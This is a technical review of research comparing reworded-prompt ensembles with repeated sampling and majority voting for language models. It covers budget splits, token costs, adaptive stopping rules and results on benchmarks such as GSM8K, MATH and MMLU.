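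These figures probably overstate what a user would get. Each model's figure is the best result from three sources of rewordings (the model itself, another model and a pool of four models). Someone with a new problem would have to choose a source beforehand. With two of the three sources, other models did some or all of the rewording, so part of the gain may come from those models' understanding of the problem.

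In another experiment, the researchers added different kinds of text to the prompt and drew 40 answers from GPT-4o-mini. Adding a relevant idea for solving the problem worked best. Rephrasings of the question did less well, and unrelated baking tips or an exact repetition of the question brought no improvement. The researchers suggest that a close rephrasing changes the model's behaviour too little. Keeping the original question alongside each rephrasing may also have weakened the effect.

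*StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) reports larger gains from turning programming problems into stories. The model picks a type of algorithm and a literary genre, then retells the task, its constraints and its examples as a narrative. For each problem, the researchers drew five answers to the stories alone and five to the stories followed by the original text, and compared them with ten answers to the original. On difficult problems from the contest site Codeforces, with each model writing its own stories, pass@10 rose from 60.0% to 67.6% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 38.9% to 50.6% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 47.2% to 51.0% for Claude-3.5-Haiku. On the easier HumanEval problems, GPT-4.1-mini dropped from 96.2% to 94.3%.

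When Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the stories for eight open models, their average on Codeforces rose from 19.0% to 28.6%. When three open models wrote the stories instead, the averages were between 22.3% and 23.5%, compared with 18.0% for resampling. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, resampling averaged 26.4% and the stories by open models averaged 26.1%, 29.4% and 28.9%. Part of the gain clearly comes from using a stronger model to write the stories. Open models often failed to follow the required format, and the researchers scored only valid stories, so the comparisons between resampling and stories by open models don't cover exactly the same material.

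A story of this kind does more than reword the problem, because it is built around a choice of algorithm. The comparison also puts resampling at a disadvantage. Jang and colleagues generated all the code at a temperature of 0.2, which suits a single attempt better than ten, but generated the stories at 1.0.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval at five temperatures from 0 to 1.4, and coverage from resampling generally improved as the temperature rose. With each method at its best temperature, added instructions beat resampling by only 2.6% and added ideas by 1.3%. They did not run this test with rewordings.

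Stronger models also have less to gain. With 100 answers per HumanEval problem, having the model vary its own prompts raised the share of problems solved from 90.9% to 95.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 94.5% to 95.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, but left Qwen2.5-72B at 96.3%. Part of this is a ceiling effect, because the largest model had only about six problems left to solve.

Resampling stops helping sooner when a model uses only a few approaches to a problem. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes how pass@k then levels off at a low k, and proposes changing the model instead of the prompt, which isn't an option for someone who can only buy calls to a finished model. The model writes several solutions in a row, each time given its earlier attempts and asked for something different, and is then trained on the results. This raised coverage with 100 or more attempts by 10.8 to 12.5 points on three coding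 benchmarks.

More variety does not always raise coverage, either. *GuidedSampling* (2025) divided 100 calls among K ideas for solving a problem, and pass@50 rose with K at first but then fell. The theorem rules out such a fall when all the ideas are equally promising beforehand, so the later ideas were probably worse than the first ones. The same could happen with a long list of rewordings.

### Weaker checks

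Some reported coverage gains come from tasks where no real checker exists. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Wang, Chen and colleagues drew 100 answers per question and counted a question as solved if any of them matched the answer key. Adding varied solution ideas raised this score from 78.5% to 87.0%. But random guessing among ten options would score more than 99.9% by the same measure, so a higher score may only mean that the model named more of the options. A user without the answer key would still have to choose among the model's answers. When the researchers chose answers by majority vote on competition mathematics problems, varied prompts brought no consistent improvement.

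A model can also write its own tests. Wang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write ten tests for each programming problem and counted a solution as correct if it passed at least one. Varied prompts still scored higher than resampling, but a wrong program can easily pass one of ten tests.

Tests that the model writes itself are even riskier when the question has been reworded. Suppose a problem asks for the number of customers who placed at least three orders, and a rewording changes "at least three" to "more than three". A program that solves the reworded problem leaves out customers with exactly three orders. Tests based on the original question can catch this mistake, in which case the rewording only wastes calls. But if the model writes its tests from the faulty rewording, the wrong program passes them.

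## Splitting the budget and counting its cost

Someone with 40 calls could ask 40 wordings once each or two wordings 20 times each. By the variance formula alone, more wordings are always better for a fixed N, but the first few bring most of the benefit. Going from one wording to eight removes 87.5% of the between-wording term, and going from eight to 40 removes only another 10% of the original term. Beyond a handful of wordings, the exact number can therefore depend on other considerations.

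### Choosing K and M

Zhou and colleagues varied K while holding N at 40. The table shows GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy in percent on four sets of math questions, using rewordings from the one-line prompt.

| Wordings (K) | Answers each (M) | GSM8K | AQuA | MATH | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 40 | 76.3 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| 1 rewording | 40 | 72.2 | 63.4 | 55.0 | 48.4 | 59.8 |
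| 2 rewordings | 20 | 76.0 | 65.8 | 56.5 | 52.8 | 62.8 |
| 4 rewordings | 10 | 77.7 | 67.3 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 64.6 |
| 8 rewordings | 5 | 79.3 | 68.1 | 59.5 | 55.6 | 65.6 |

Replacing the original with a single rewording lowered the score by 4 points on average, and it took four rewordings to make up the loss. Going from one rewording to two added about 3 points, from two to four about 2, and from four to eight about 1. Each set had only about 300 questions, so chance could explain the last gain. When the model first saw examples of successful rewordings, the average was 65.5% with two rewordings and 66.6% with eight, which suggests that better rewordings reduce the number needed. The researchers didn't try more than eight, so they didn't test whether one answer per wording would have been best.

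These ensembles also left out the original wording. Including it limits the loss when the original is better than its rewordings. If the original has solve rate $q_0$, the rewordings average $\bar q$, and the original gets a share w of the calls, then the long-run share of right answers is

$$w\,q_0 + (1-w)\,\bar q$$

If the calls are split equally among K wordings, the original wording's share is w = 1/K. Take a question with two possible answers, where $q_0$ is 0.7 and $\bar q$ is 0.45. The vote ends up right with two or four wordings, where the correct answer's expected share of the vote is 57.5% and 51.3%, but wrong with eight, where it is 48.1%. If $q_0$ is 0.4 and $\bar q$ is 0.55, the vote ends up wrong with two wordings (47.5%) and right with four or eight. Using fewer wordings, or giving the original a larger share of the calls, therefore works better when the original is stronger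 than the rewordings, and the opposite works better when it is weaker.

Paraphrases can change a question's meaning, which is another reason to spend some calls on the original wording. In the robot experiments of *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, one of the researchers judged that 78 of 240 paraphrases (32%) changed the task, although a language model had approved them. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 400 generated paraphrases, which mostly used a simpler check, comparing the numbers in the original and the paraphrase. The numbers differed in 13 paraphrases (3.25%), and six paraphrases, which may include some of those 13, broke off mid-sentence. For eight GSM8K questions, the rewordings were identical to one another, so an ensemble would have had fewer distinct wordings than it appeared to.

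Even with the risk of drift, calls not used on the original question are safer spread across several rewordings than given to one. Suppose 7.6% of rewordings are faulty, the rate implied by the human checks of GSM8K rewordings described earlier, and that the faults are independent. If 40 calls are split evenly between the original and one rewording, faulty wordings supply about 1.5 votes on average. Splitting the calls evenly among the original and seven rewordings raises that average to 2.7, but it lowers the chance that faulty wordings supply at least half the votes from one in 13 to about one in 1,000.

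Researchers have split the budget in quite different ways. Kozodoi and colleagues take one answer to each of two, four or six rewordings, and choose the number for each dataset using separate questions with known answers. The theorem-proving ensembles described in the last section divide the budget equally among the original and seven rewrites, and StoryCoder includes the original text in half of its prompts. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* reports results both with and without the original among the K wordings.

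If there are no graded questions to tune on, a reasonable starting point for a vote is the original wording plus three to seven rewordings, with extra calls for the original if it is clear and conventional. This is a judgement based on the calculations and table above, not a tested optimum. If the question has only two possible answers and every call uses a newly drawn wording, N should be odd, because adding one more vote to an odd number does not improve accuracy on average.

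### Two formulas for a different problem

Two recent papers give different exact rules for splitting a budget. Oyama and colleagues recommend one response per prompt. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, recommends that the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt both grow with the square root of the budget. For 40 calls, the first rule gives 40 prompts with one response each, and the second gives about four prompts with ten responses each.

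The first rule comes from applying the variance formula for votes to an estimate of the distance between two language models. One response per prompt is enough because Oyama and colleagues only need an accurate average over all prompts, not an accurate value for each one.

Nowak wants to estimate how often a model disagrees with its own most common answer to a yes/no question. If the model says yes with probability p, this rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and the aim is to average it over a set of questions. One answer per question is useless here, because a single answer always agrees with itself and the estimated rate would be zero. Nowak proves that the expected squared error is at most

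$$\frac{1}{8K} + \frac{1}{\pi M} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

for K questions with M answers each. The first term comes from sampling too few questions and the second from the tendency to underestimate disagreement with few answers. With N = KM fixed, the bound is smallest at $K = \sqrt{\pi N/8}$ and $M = \sqrt{8N/\pi}$.

The rules differ because they concern different quantities. Oyama and colleagues also define a version of their distance that first subtracts each prompt's average, which requires at least two responses per prompt. Neither rule is a guide to splitting calls on a single question. Both treat the prompts as a sample from a larger set, and neither measures whether a vote picks the right answer. As the nine-vote examples showed, a split with lower variance can make the vote less accurate.

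### What the calls cost

Equal numbers of answers do not mean equal cost, because someone has to pay for the rewordings. Providers typically charge by the token, with a higher price for output than for input. Let the question have Q tokens and each answer L tokens, let W be the number of new wordings, and let output cost r times as much as input. If one call writes all the new wordings and each is about as long as the original, the total cost in units of one input token is

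$$C = \underbrace{(Q + rWQ)}_{\text{rewording}} + \underbrace{NQ}_{\text{input}} + \underbrace{rNL}_{\text{output}}$$

The formula leaves out the short instruction to reword. Repeated sampling has the same cost without the first bracket.

If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, a call that rewords a 200-token question seven times costs 200 + 5 × 7 × 200 = 7,200 units, where a unit is the price of one input token. A 300-token answer costs 200 + 5 × 300 = 1,700 units, so eight answers cost 13,600. Rewording adds 53%, which would pay for about four more samples of the original question. If each answer has 5,000 tokens, as it may with a model that reasons at length, eight answers cost 201,600 units and rewording adds less than 4%.

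| New wordings | Cost of rewording | Added to eight 300-token answers | Added to eight 5,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 3,200 | 24% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 7,200 | 53% | 3.6% |

The cost of rewording is therefore a reason to use fewer wordings when answers are short, but it hardly matters when they are long. Kozodoi and colleagues still found rewording the better value per dollar in their tests, after counting the extra call.

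If the same model checks each rewording by reading it next to the original and replying with one token, seven checks add about 2,800 units, a further 21% in the 300-token case. A model that reasons before it writes the rewordings also produces output tokens that the formula leaves out.

When a question comes with a long document, rewording only the question costs much less than rewording both, and there is less text whose meaning could change. Suppose a 50-token question is about a 10,000-token document, and each answer is 300 tokens long. Rewording both the question and the document seven times would cost almost four times as much as the eight answers. Rewording only the question would add about 2% to the cost of the answers.

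Repeated sampling can also reduce input processing. A model processes the prompt before it writes anything, so a server can process one prompt once and draw all N answers from it. In standard language models, the result for each token depends only on the tokens before it, so two different prompts can share this work only up to the first token where they differ. Rewordings can share the processing of a long document, instructions or worked examples if this material comes before the question. If the question comes first, they can share almost none of the work.

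If the provider passed on the full saving in the 300-token example, eight samples of the original would cost 12,200 units instead of 13,600. The ensemble would still cost 20,800, so its extra cost over resampling would rise from 53% to 70%.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

A fair test should charge the ensemble for its rewordings. *Sample More, Reflect Less* describes a way to do this without running a separate baseline for every possible cost:

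1. Draw 16 answers to each question in its original wording.
2. For several values of N up to 16, pick N of these answers at random, take a majority vote, and record whether it is right and how many tokens the N answers used. Repeat this 200 times for each N.
3. Plot average accuracy against average tokens, which gives the self-consistency curve.
4. Run the other method and measure its average cost per question, including every intermediate call.
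5. Read the curve at that cost, drawing a straight line between the two nearest values of N, and compare the accuracies on the same questions.

For example, a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 70.1% on GSM8K with one answer (297 tokens) and 80.9% with 16 (4,749 tokens). Having the model choose the best of eight answers scored 71.3% and used 2,369 tokens. For the same number of tokens, the curve gives 79.1%, which is 7.7 points higher when calculated from unrounded figures. A comparison with only the one-answer score would have shown a slight gain for choosing the best of eight.

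The study's main comparison counts only output tokens. Counting input tokens too increased the loss to 9.1 points, because the model had to reread eight full solutions before choosing one. The straight lines make self-consistency look slightly worse than it is, because the true curve bends above them.

None of the methods in the study rewords the question, but the procedure would also work for an ensemble that does. In the 300-token example, eight answers and their seven rewordings use as much of the budget as 12.2 samples, so the fair comparison is with self-consistency at about 12 answers rather than eight. On the small Qwen model's curve, that would raise the baseline by roughly a point. The correction matters less when N is large, because eight rewordings add only 12% to the budget for 40 such answers, and the curve is usually almost flat by 40 answers.

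The effects in question are about one point, which small tests can't measure. With 150 questions, the study could reliably detect only differences of 5 to 6 points. Its typical standard error was 2.6 points, so it would need around 1,000 questions for a 2-point difference to exceed its margin of error.

### Stopping when the answers agree

The splits so far fix the number of calls in advance, but easy questions may need only a few. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced Adaptive-Consistency, an early method that stops sampling once one answer has a clear lead:

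1. Draw one answer and add it to the count.
2. Take the counts $v_1$ and $v_2$ of the two most common answers, and calculate the probability that the leader really is the more likely of the two:

$$P = \Pr\bigl(X > \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr), \quad X \sim \text{Beta}(v_1+1,\, v_2+1)$$

3. If P is above 0.95, or if the count has reached 40, return the leading answer. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The Beta distribution here describes how plausible each value of the leader's share is after those votes, if every value was equally plausible beforehand. By this formula, four identical answers are enough to stop (P = 0.97), but three are not (0.94). Stopping requires six votes for the leader if another answer has one vote, and eight if it has two.

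Across 17 datasets and three models, the method used 3.3 times fewer samples on average and lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it used 10 samples instead of 40. But the calls must run one after another, so a user may wait longer than for 40 simultaneous calls.

The rule depends only on which answer leads, so it also stops early when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. The formula treats votes as independent, but in an ensemble, several answers to one randomly chosen wording count for less than the same number of independent votes. Four matching answers are therefore a better reason to stop if they come from four wordings rather than one.

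If a service returns the model's probabilities, each reasoned answer can provide more information than a single vote. In *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the probability of every option at the end of each chain of thought. On a multiple-choice test with small open models, their stopping rule needed 46.4% to 95.6% fewer chains than rules that used only the final answers. The reduction was largest where the top two answers were closest.

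In their theory, the number of chains needed depends on Δ, the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. With final answers alone, the number grows in proportion to 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples it. If every chain reports the same probabilities, the number grows only in proportion to 1/Δ. If every chain ends with almost all its probability on one answer, the probabilities add nothing, so models that end this way after long reasoning would gain little from them.

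### Moving calls from easy questions to hard ones

Someone with many questions can save calls on the easy ones and spend them on others. *PETS* does this in two settings. In one, all the questions are available from the start, and the method estimates how likely the model is to give each possible answer to each question. It gives the next call to the question where one more answer could most increase the chance of finding the model's most common answer, then updates its estimate and repeats until the budget runs out.

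When questions arrive one at a time, the method first uses training questions to learn how quickly votes settle at different levels of difficulty. It then draws four answers to each new question. These can split in only five ways, from all the same to all different, and the method uses the split to estimate the question's difficulty and decide how many more answers to draw. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the two versions matched the vote that an unlimited budget would give on every question, using up to 75% and 55% fewer samples respectively than dividing the budget equally among questions.

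Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, proposes a simpler method, UAB:

1. Draw the same small number of answers to every question, two by default.
2. Measure the disagreement H for each question, from 0 if all the answers match to 1 if all differ, and convert it into an estimated solve rate $p = e^{-H}$.
3. Give each remaining call to the question with the largest $p(1-p)^m$, where m is the number of answers it has been given so far. This is the estimated chance that the next answer is the first correct one.
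4. Draw the extra answers and take a majority vote for each question over all its answers.

With two initial answers per question, the formula gives no more calls to questions whose answers match and divides the remaining calls equally among the others. For example, with four questions and 16 calls, answering each question twice uses eight calls. If the answers match on two questions, the other two get four more calls each, for a total of six each.

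Once each question has three initial answers, the formula can rank the questions by the value of the next call. If a question's answers split two to one, its estimated solve rate is 0.56 and the next call is worth 0.048. If all three answers differ, the estimated solve rate is only 0.37, but the next call is worth 0.093, so the question ranks higher.

Nguyen compared the methods on five reasoning benchmarks, with an average budget of four answers per question. The table shows average accuracy in percent for three of the five models.

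| Model | One answer | Four for every question | Adaptive-Consistency | PETS | UAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.4 | 45.0 | 45.2 | 40.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 41.8 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0 | 59.8 | 61.8 | 56.7 | 62.9 |

UAB beat an equal split by 2 to 3 points in all three cases, and by 2.3 points on average over all five models. PETS did worse than an equal split, although the PETS paper reports consistent gains. Four answers per question may be too few for PETS to make useful estimates, and the comparison comes from a paper that proposes a competing method.

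All of these methods vary the number of answers but not the wording. If a model misreads a question the same way twice, its two answers match and UAB gives the question no more calls. Using a rewording for one of the two initial answers might reveal the misreading, but this requires one rewording per question.

### A new wording or another sample?

An adaptive ensemble could choose after each answer whether to sample the same wording again or try a new one. The following rules are only a sketch, and no published work seems to have tested them on single questions.

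For a vote, the rule could compare disagreement within wordings with disagreement between them:

1. Draw three answers to the original and two to one rewording. If all five match, stop.
2. Otherwise, list all pairs of answers. Calculate the share of pairs that disagree when both answers come from the same wording, and the share when they come from different wordings.
3. If the second share is clearly larger, the wording probably matters, so write a new version from the original and answer that next. If not, sample the original again, which costs less and carries no risk of drift.
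4. Repeat until one answer has a clear lead or the budget runs out.

Suppose the original gives A, A, A and the rewording gives B, B. No pair of answers from the same wording disagrees, but all six pairs from different wordings do, so the next call goes to a new wording. If the original gives A, A, B and the rewording gives A, B, three of the four same-wording pairs disagree, as do three of the six different-wording pairs. Chance is enough to explain the disagreement between wordings, so the next call goes to the original. Five answers are very few for this comparison, so the threshold for trying a new wording would have to come from similar questions. A faulty rewording could also cause the disagreement, so the next version should start from the original text.

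With a checker, the choice is simpler because every call before the last is a failure. Suppose the user expects a solve rate of 30% for the original and 20% for a rewording, and gives each expectation the weight of two earlier attempts. After f failures, the estimate for the original is 0.6/(2 + f), which is 20% after one failure and 15% after two. The user should switch to a rewording after the second failure. One failure lowers that rewording's estimate from 20% to 13%, so the next call should use another new wording. Including the cost of writing each wording would delay the switches, but only slightly when answers are long.

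The closest tested methods solve related problems. *Progressive Content Refinement with Decaying Reward Joint LinUCB* (2026) describes REx, a 2024 program-repair method that uses test results to choose between refining a promising program and exploring another. REx solved more problems with fewer calls, but it chooses between candidate programs rather than wordings of the question. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) sets out an experiment in which a program learns which of six fixed instructions works best for GPT-4o on school science questions, using one call per step and feedback on whether the answer was correct. This method requires graded questions, and it finds an instruction that works well on average rather than the best wording of one new question.

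## Tests that reword the question

At least three teams have compared a reformulation ensemble with self-consistency on language models that write out their reasoning. The ensemble scored higher on average each time, usually by one to three points. Because these leads are small, the comparison depends heavily on how many answers each method had and whether the model still saw the original question.

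### Forty answers from older models

The 2024 test by Zhou and colleagues best isolates the effect of rewording, because both methods used 40 answers and the same model wrote the rewordings. In the GPT-3.5-turbo results given earlier, eight rewordings from the one-line prompt beat the original wording by 1.9 points on average. If one method is right and the other wrong on 15% of questions (a guess), the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points for a set of 300 questions and 1.1 points for all four sets together. The average gain suggests that rewording helps, but chance could explain even the largest gain on a single set, which was 3.0 points.

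Meta's Llama 2 70B gained 1.6 points on GSM8K, 0.9 on AQuA and 2.8 on MMLU. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its score rose from 10.5% to 28.1%. Pooling several wordings can't be the main reason for this, because a single rewording already raised the score to 24.6%. On the other three sets, a single rewording lowered the score by 2.4 to 7.7 points. The original MATH texts seem to have had some problem, perhaps in their formatting, that any rewriting removed. In one of the team's examples for GPT-3.5-turbo, the rewriting changed a few words and the typesetting command for fractions, and the solve rate rose from 20% to 65%.

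The researchers stress the gains on "hard" problems, those whose original wording had a solve rate of 50% or less. For GPT-3.5-turbo on GSM8K, these made up 31.3% of the problems. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

| 40 answers to | All problems | Hard problems | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original wording | 76.3% | 24.5% | 100% |
| One rewording | 72.2% | 27.7% | 92.5% |
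| Eight rewordings | 79.3% | 39.4% | 97.5% |

The original wording gets 100% on the other problems by definition, since a solve rate above 50% always wins the vote. All its failures are therefore on the hard problems, so any alternative looks good there. Even the single rewording, which did worse overall, beat it on the hard problems. The column for all problems gives the fair comparison. Still, the eight rewordings lost only 2.5% of the easier problems and gained 15 points on the hard ones.

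Zhou and colleagues suggest why mixing better and worse wordings can help. When a rewording lowered the solve rate, the model's answers usually scattered and only rarely converged on one wrong answer. The votes from such a wording are split among many answers, while nearly all the votes from a good wording go to the right one.

Their data also measure sensitivity to wording better than most studies designed to measure it. For each GSM8K problem, they compared 40 answers to the original with 40 answers to one rewording. The solve rate rose by more than 25 points for 11.7% of the problems and fell by more than 25 points for 13%. If wording made no difference, changes that large would occur in at most about 2.5% of problems. Some rewordings may have changed the problem's meaning, but the solve rate clearly depended on the text.

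The team also reports how much the solve rate varied across nine wordings of each GSM8K problem. With rewordings guided by successful examples, the standard deviation was 16.2 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 9.7 for GPT-4. These figures are harder to interpret because each rewording's solve rate may come from only five answers, as in the ensemble with K = 8. In that case, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 18 points at a solve rate of 80%.

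In another test, both methods had four worked solutions in the prompt, and the ensemble used eight guided rewordings. The average gain was 5.2 points for Llama 2, 4.0 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 2.0 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was tested on only 100 questions per set, so its gain was eight more correct answers out of 400. The researchers used known answers to select the examples that guided the rewording, and this may account for part of the gains.

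The 40 calls exclude those that wrote the rewordings, which add little to the total with this many answers. They also exclude the one-time search for the eight guiding examples. Finding each example took roughly five training problems, and every candidate needed its own set of sampled answers.

Raising the sampling temperature did not bring the same benefit. On a quarter of the MMLU questions, self-consistency's accuracy was 49% at temperatures of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. On a quarter of the AQuA questions, its accuracy was 68% at 0.7 and 0.9, and 64% at 1.0.

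### Three answers against ten

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Para-Consistency*, aimed to reduce the number of samples rather than improve accuracy. They argued that sampling at a high temperature produces many poor lines of reasoning, so a vote needs many samples. Their method takes three greedy answers, one to the original question and one to each of two rewordings. GPT-3.5-turbo answered by writing a short Python program, which a computer then ran. The table compares the method's accuracy, in percent, with that of self-consistency at a temperature of 0.7.

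| Question set | One greedy answer | 5 samples | 10 samples | Original and 2 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 83.8 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 82.5 | 86.3 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| ASDIV (word problems) | 85.8 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with large numbers) | 56.8 | 59.8 | 60.6 | 66.3 |
| Date understanding | 77.2 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 79.0 |

The ensemble's three answers did better than ten samples on four of the five sets. Writing the two rewordings took one more call, so the ensemble used four calls in total, still fewer than the ten used for sampling.

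It is less clear that the variety of wordings produced the gain. When the model answered a rewording, Chen and colleagues also included the original question in the prompt, because GPT-3.5's rewordings lost some key information. They also asked for rewordings that would make the problem clearer. Each of the two extra answers therefore came from a prompt that stated the question twice, once in a clarified form, and that alone may have made those answers better. A single answer to a prompt containing the original and one rewording would have tested this, but the published results don't include that condition.

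One of their cases shows how much the original text mattered. Lorraine trades 90% of her 30 small stickers for large buttons, at three stickers per button. She trades half of her 40 large stickers for one large button each and the other half for three small buttons each, so she ends up with 9 + 20 + 60 = 89 buttons. Both rewordings left out how many small stickers she trades for a large button, and neither asked how many buttons she ends up with. When the model saw each rewording alongside the original, it still answered 89 both times, and those two answers outvoted the 107 it gave for the original alone. Five samples of the original gave 110, 107, 107, 80 and 0, so self-consistency returned 107. An ensemble that showed the model only the rewordings could have solved this problem only by luck.

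### Labels and facts without reasoning

When a model answers in a word or two without reasoning first, resampling adds little, so rewording might be more useful. Two teams tested rewording on such tasks.

In *Paraphrase and Aggregate with Large Language Models for Minimizing Intent Classification Errors*, Yadav, Tang and Srinivasan (2024) studied classifiers that sort customer requests by purpose. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to assign one of 150 labels in the CLINC dataset, or one of 38 in a banking dataset. A second copy of the model, trained to paraphrase, wrote five rewordings of each request. The scores below are F1 scores, which penalise both wrong uses of a label and missed ones.

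| Method | Answers per request | CLINC | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 96.29 | 94.04 |
| Vote over samples (temperature 0.9) | 6 | 96.18 | 93.62 |
| Vote over original and 5 rewordings | 6 | 96.28 | 93.52 |
| Same vote, only if the first answer is uncertain | 2.6 on CLINC | 96.32 | 94.42 |
| Trained model chooses, only if uncertain | 2.6 on CLINC | 97.13 | 94.94 |

Voting over rewordings was no better than a single answer, and about equal to voting over samples. The paper's headline result, 22.7% fewer errors on CLINC and 15.1% fewer on the banking set, comes from the last row, where a third copy of the model reads all six versions with their labels and confidence scores and chooses the final label. This copy was trained on examples with known labels. The researchers did not test the same trained model on six samples from one wording, so we can't attribute the gain to rewording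 alone.

One request shows why the chooser does better than a vote. For "what is the reason humans even exist", the model produced "explain_meaning_of_life", a label that doesn't exist. Four of the five rewordings also led to nonexistent labels or no label, and the fifth led to the correct one, "meaning_of_life". No two of the six outputs matched, so a vote would have ended in a tie and required a guess, but the trained chooser picked the valid label.

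Voting did help on CLINC when the test included requests that fit none of the labels. The average of the scores for requests that fit a label and those that don't rose from 88.67 to 92.03. On the banking set, this average barely changed, from 77.26 to 77.31. Neither test included a self-consistency baseline.

In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) asked seven older models about 12,500 facts, such as where a person died or is buried. A program made 29 variants of each question by swapping in synonyms, translating into one of five languages and back, or deleting common words. It then added up the probability of each answer over all 30 versions. Accuracy rose for three of the models and fell for the other four. Accuracy dropped sharply with only one variant beside the original, and the results settled at about 20 versions.

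Poor variants seem to explain much of this. One version of "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" read "Accordingly is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" Another asked about "the goodly places", and the model answered with the Mount of Olives. Across the 30 versions, the model gave 18 different answers. It answered Erlangen to seven versions and Heidelberg, the correct answer, to only four, though it had answered the original wording correctly. Kamoda and colleagues then had GPT-3 write the variants and removed one type of fact that was especially hard to reword. Pooling now helped three of the four T5-family models but still hurt the largest. The paper has no resampling baseline, so it shows only that pooling over wordings can be better or worse than using the original wording once.

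### Six benchmarks with Claude Haiku 4.5

Kozodoi and colleagues published the most recent head-to-head test on language models in August 2026. They used about 400 questions from each of six benchmarks. Earlier sections covered two of these, MMLU and Math500 (competition mathematics). Of the others, MMMLU consists of MMLU questions in 14 languages, MMMU asks about images, HLE contains very hard questions written by experts, and IMDB asks whether a film review is positive or negative. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered with up to 200 words of reasoning. Every method used a temperature of 0.75, so the answers to different rewordings also had the randomness that self-consistency relies on.

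| Method | Average gain over one call (points) | 95% interval | Questions with disagreeing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 1.79 | 0.88 to 2.71 | 27.4% |
| Character noise | 1.25 | 0.25 to 2.21 | 37.8% |
| Self-consistency | 0.92 | 0.04 to 1.79 | 22.8% |

The last column gives the share of questions, excluding IMDB, on which the answers were not unanimous. Each method had the same number of answers. Character noise caused the most disagreement but brought a smaller gain than rewording. The researchers conclude that variety helps a vote only if the changes preserve the meaning. Their MMMU results fit this view. Rewording the text raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.1%, and slightly rotating the images or changing their brightness and contrast raised it to 67.6%. Changing both text and images lowered it to 65.1%. One point on MMMU is about four questions, so these differences are too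 small to establish a ranking.

Rewording scored 0.87 points higher than self-consistency, or about 21 questions out of 2,400. The next table shows where the difference comes from, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Benchmark | One call | Rewording | Self-consistency | Lead of rewording (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.0% | 3.8% (6) | 2.8% (2) | 4 |
| IMDB | 94.5% | 95.5% (4) | 95.5% (6) | 0 |
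| Math500 | 89.6% | 92.2% (4) | 90.6% (6) | 6 |
| MMLU | 87.8% | 89.5% (4) | 89.5% (6) | 0 |
| MMMLU | 79.8% | 82.5% (6) | 81.0% (2) | 6 |
| MMMU | 66.1% | 68.1% (2) | 67.1% (6) | 4 |

The paper gives the accuracies for MMMLU and MMMU. Most of the others can be calculated from the standard deviations it reports, because the standard deviation of right-or-wrong grades depends only on the accuracy. The figure for self-consistency on Math500 instead comes from the stated lead of 1.52 points, because its standard deviation would imply 91.9%, which doesn't fit the reported average gain. Kozodoi and colleagues write that rewording won on five of the six benchmarks, but by these figures it won on four and tied on two.

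### Unequal numbers of answers

The numbers in brackets differ because the researchers tuned them on separate questions for each method and benchmark. The two methods therefore had different budgets. On HLE and MMMLU, rewording had six answers and self-consistency had two. Ten of the 20 questions in the last column come from these two benchmarks.

Two votes with random tie-breaking are on average no better than one call, yet self-consistency with two samples beat one call by 1.25 points on MMMLU. If the vote really had two answers, that gain is due to chance and indicates the noise on a single benchmark. The published intervals imply a similar amount of noise, with a standard error of about 1.1 points for a gain measured on 400 questions. In that case, the separate questions were also too few to choose the number of answers reliably, because two samples should never have come out as the best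 choice.

The paper is inconsistent, however, about how many answers are in the vote. The main text describes a vote over k answers, but the analysis of disagreement refers to k + 1, and the tariffs example lists five answers for k = 4. If the original answer was always counted, "two samples" means three votes, and the gain on MMMLU could be real. Rewording would still have had seven answers on MMMLU, compared with three.

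The imbalance was reversed on IMDB, Math500 and MMLU, where four rewordings were compared with six samples. This may be close to an even match in compute, since writing four rewordings in the earlier example with 300-token answers would take as much compute as about 2.5 extra answers. Rewording takes relatively more compute on IMDB, because the model has to rewrite an entire film review each time. Across the three comparisons, rewording tied twice and led once, by six questions.

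Rewording's 0.87-point lead over self-consistency was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in a paired test over the six benchmark averages. The analysis of individual questions that gave the intervals above compared each method only with the single call. If rewording and self-consistency differ in correctness about as often as each differs from the single call, the standard error of the lead is roughly 0.45 points, which makes the result borderline.

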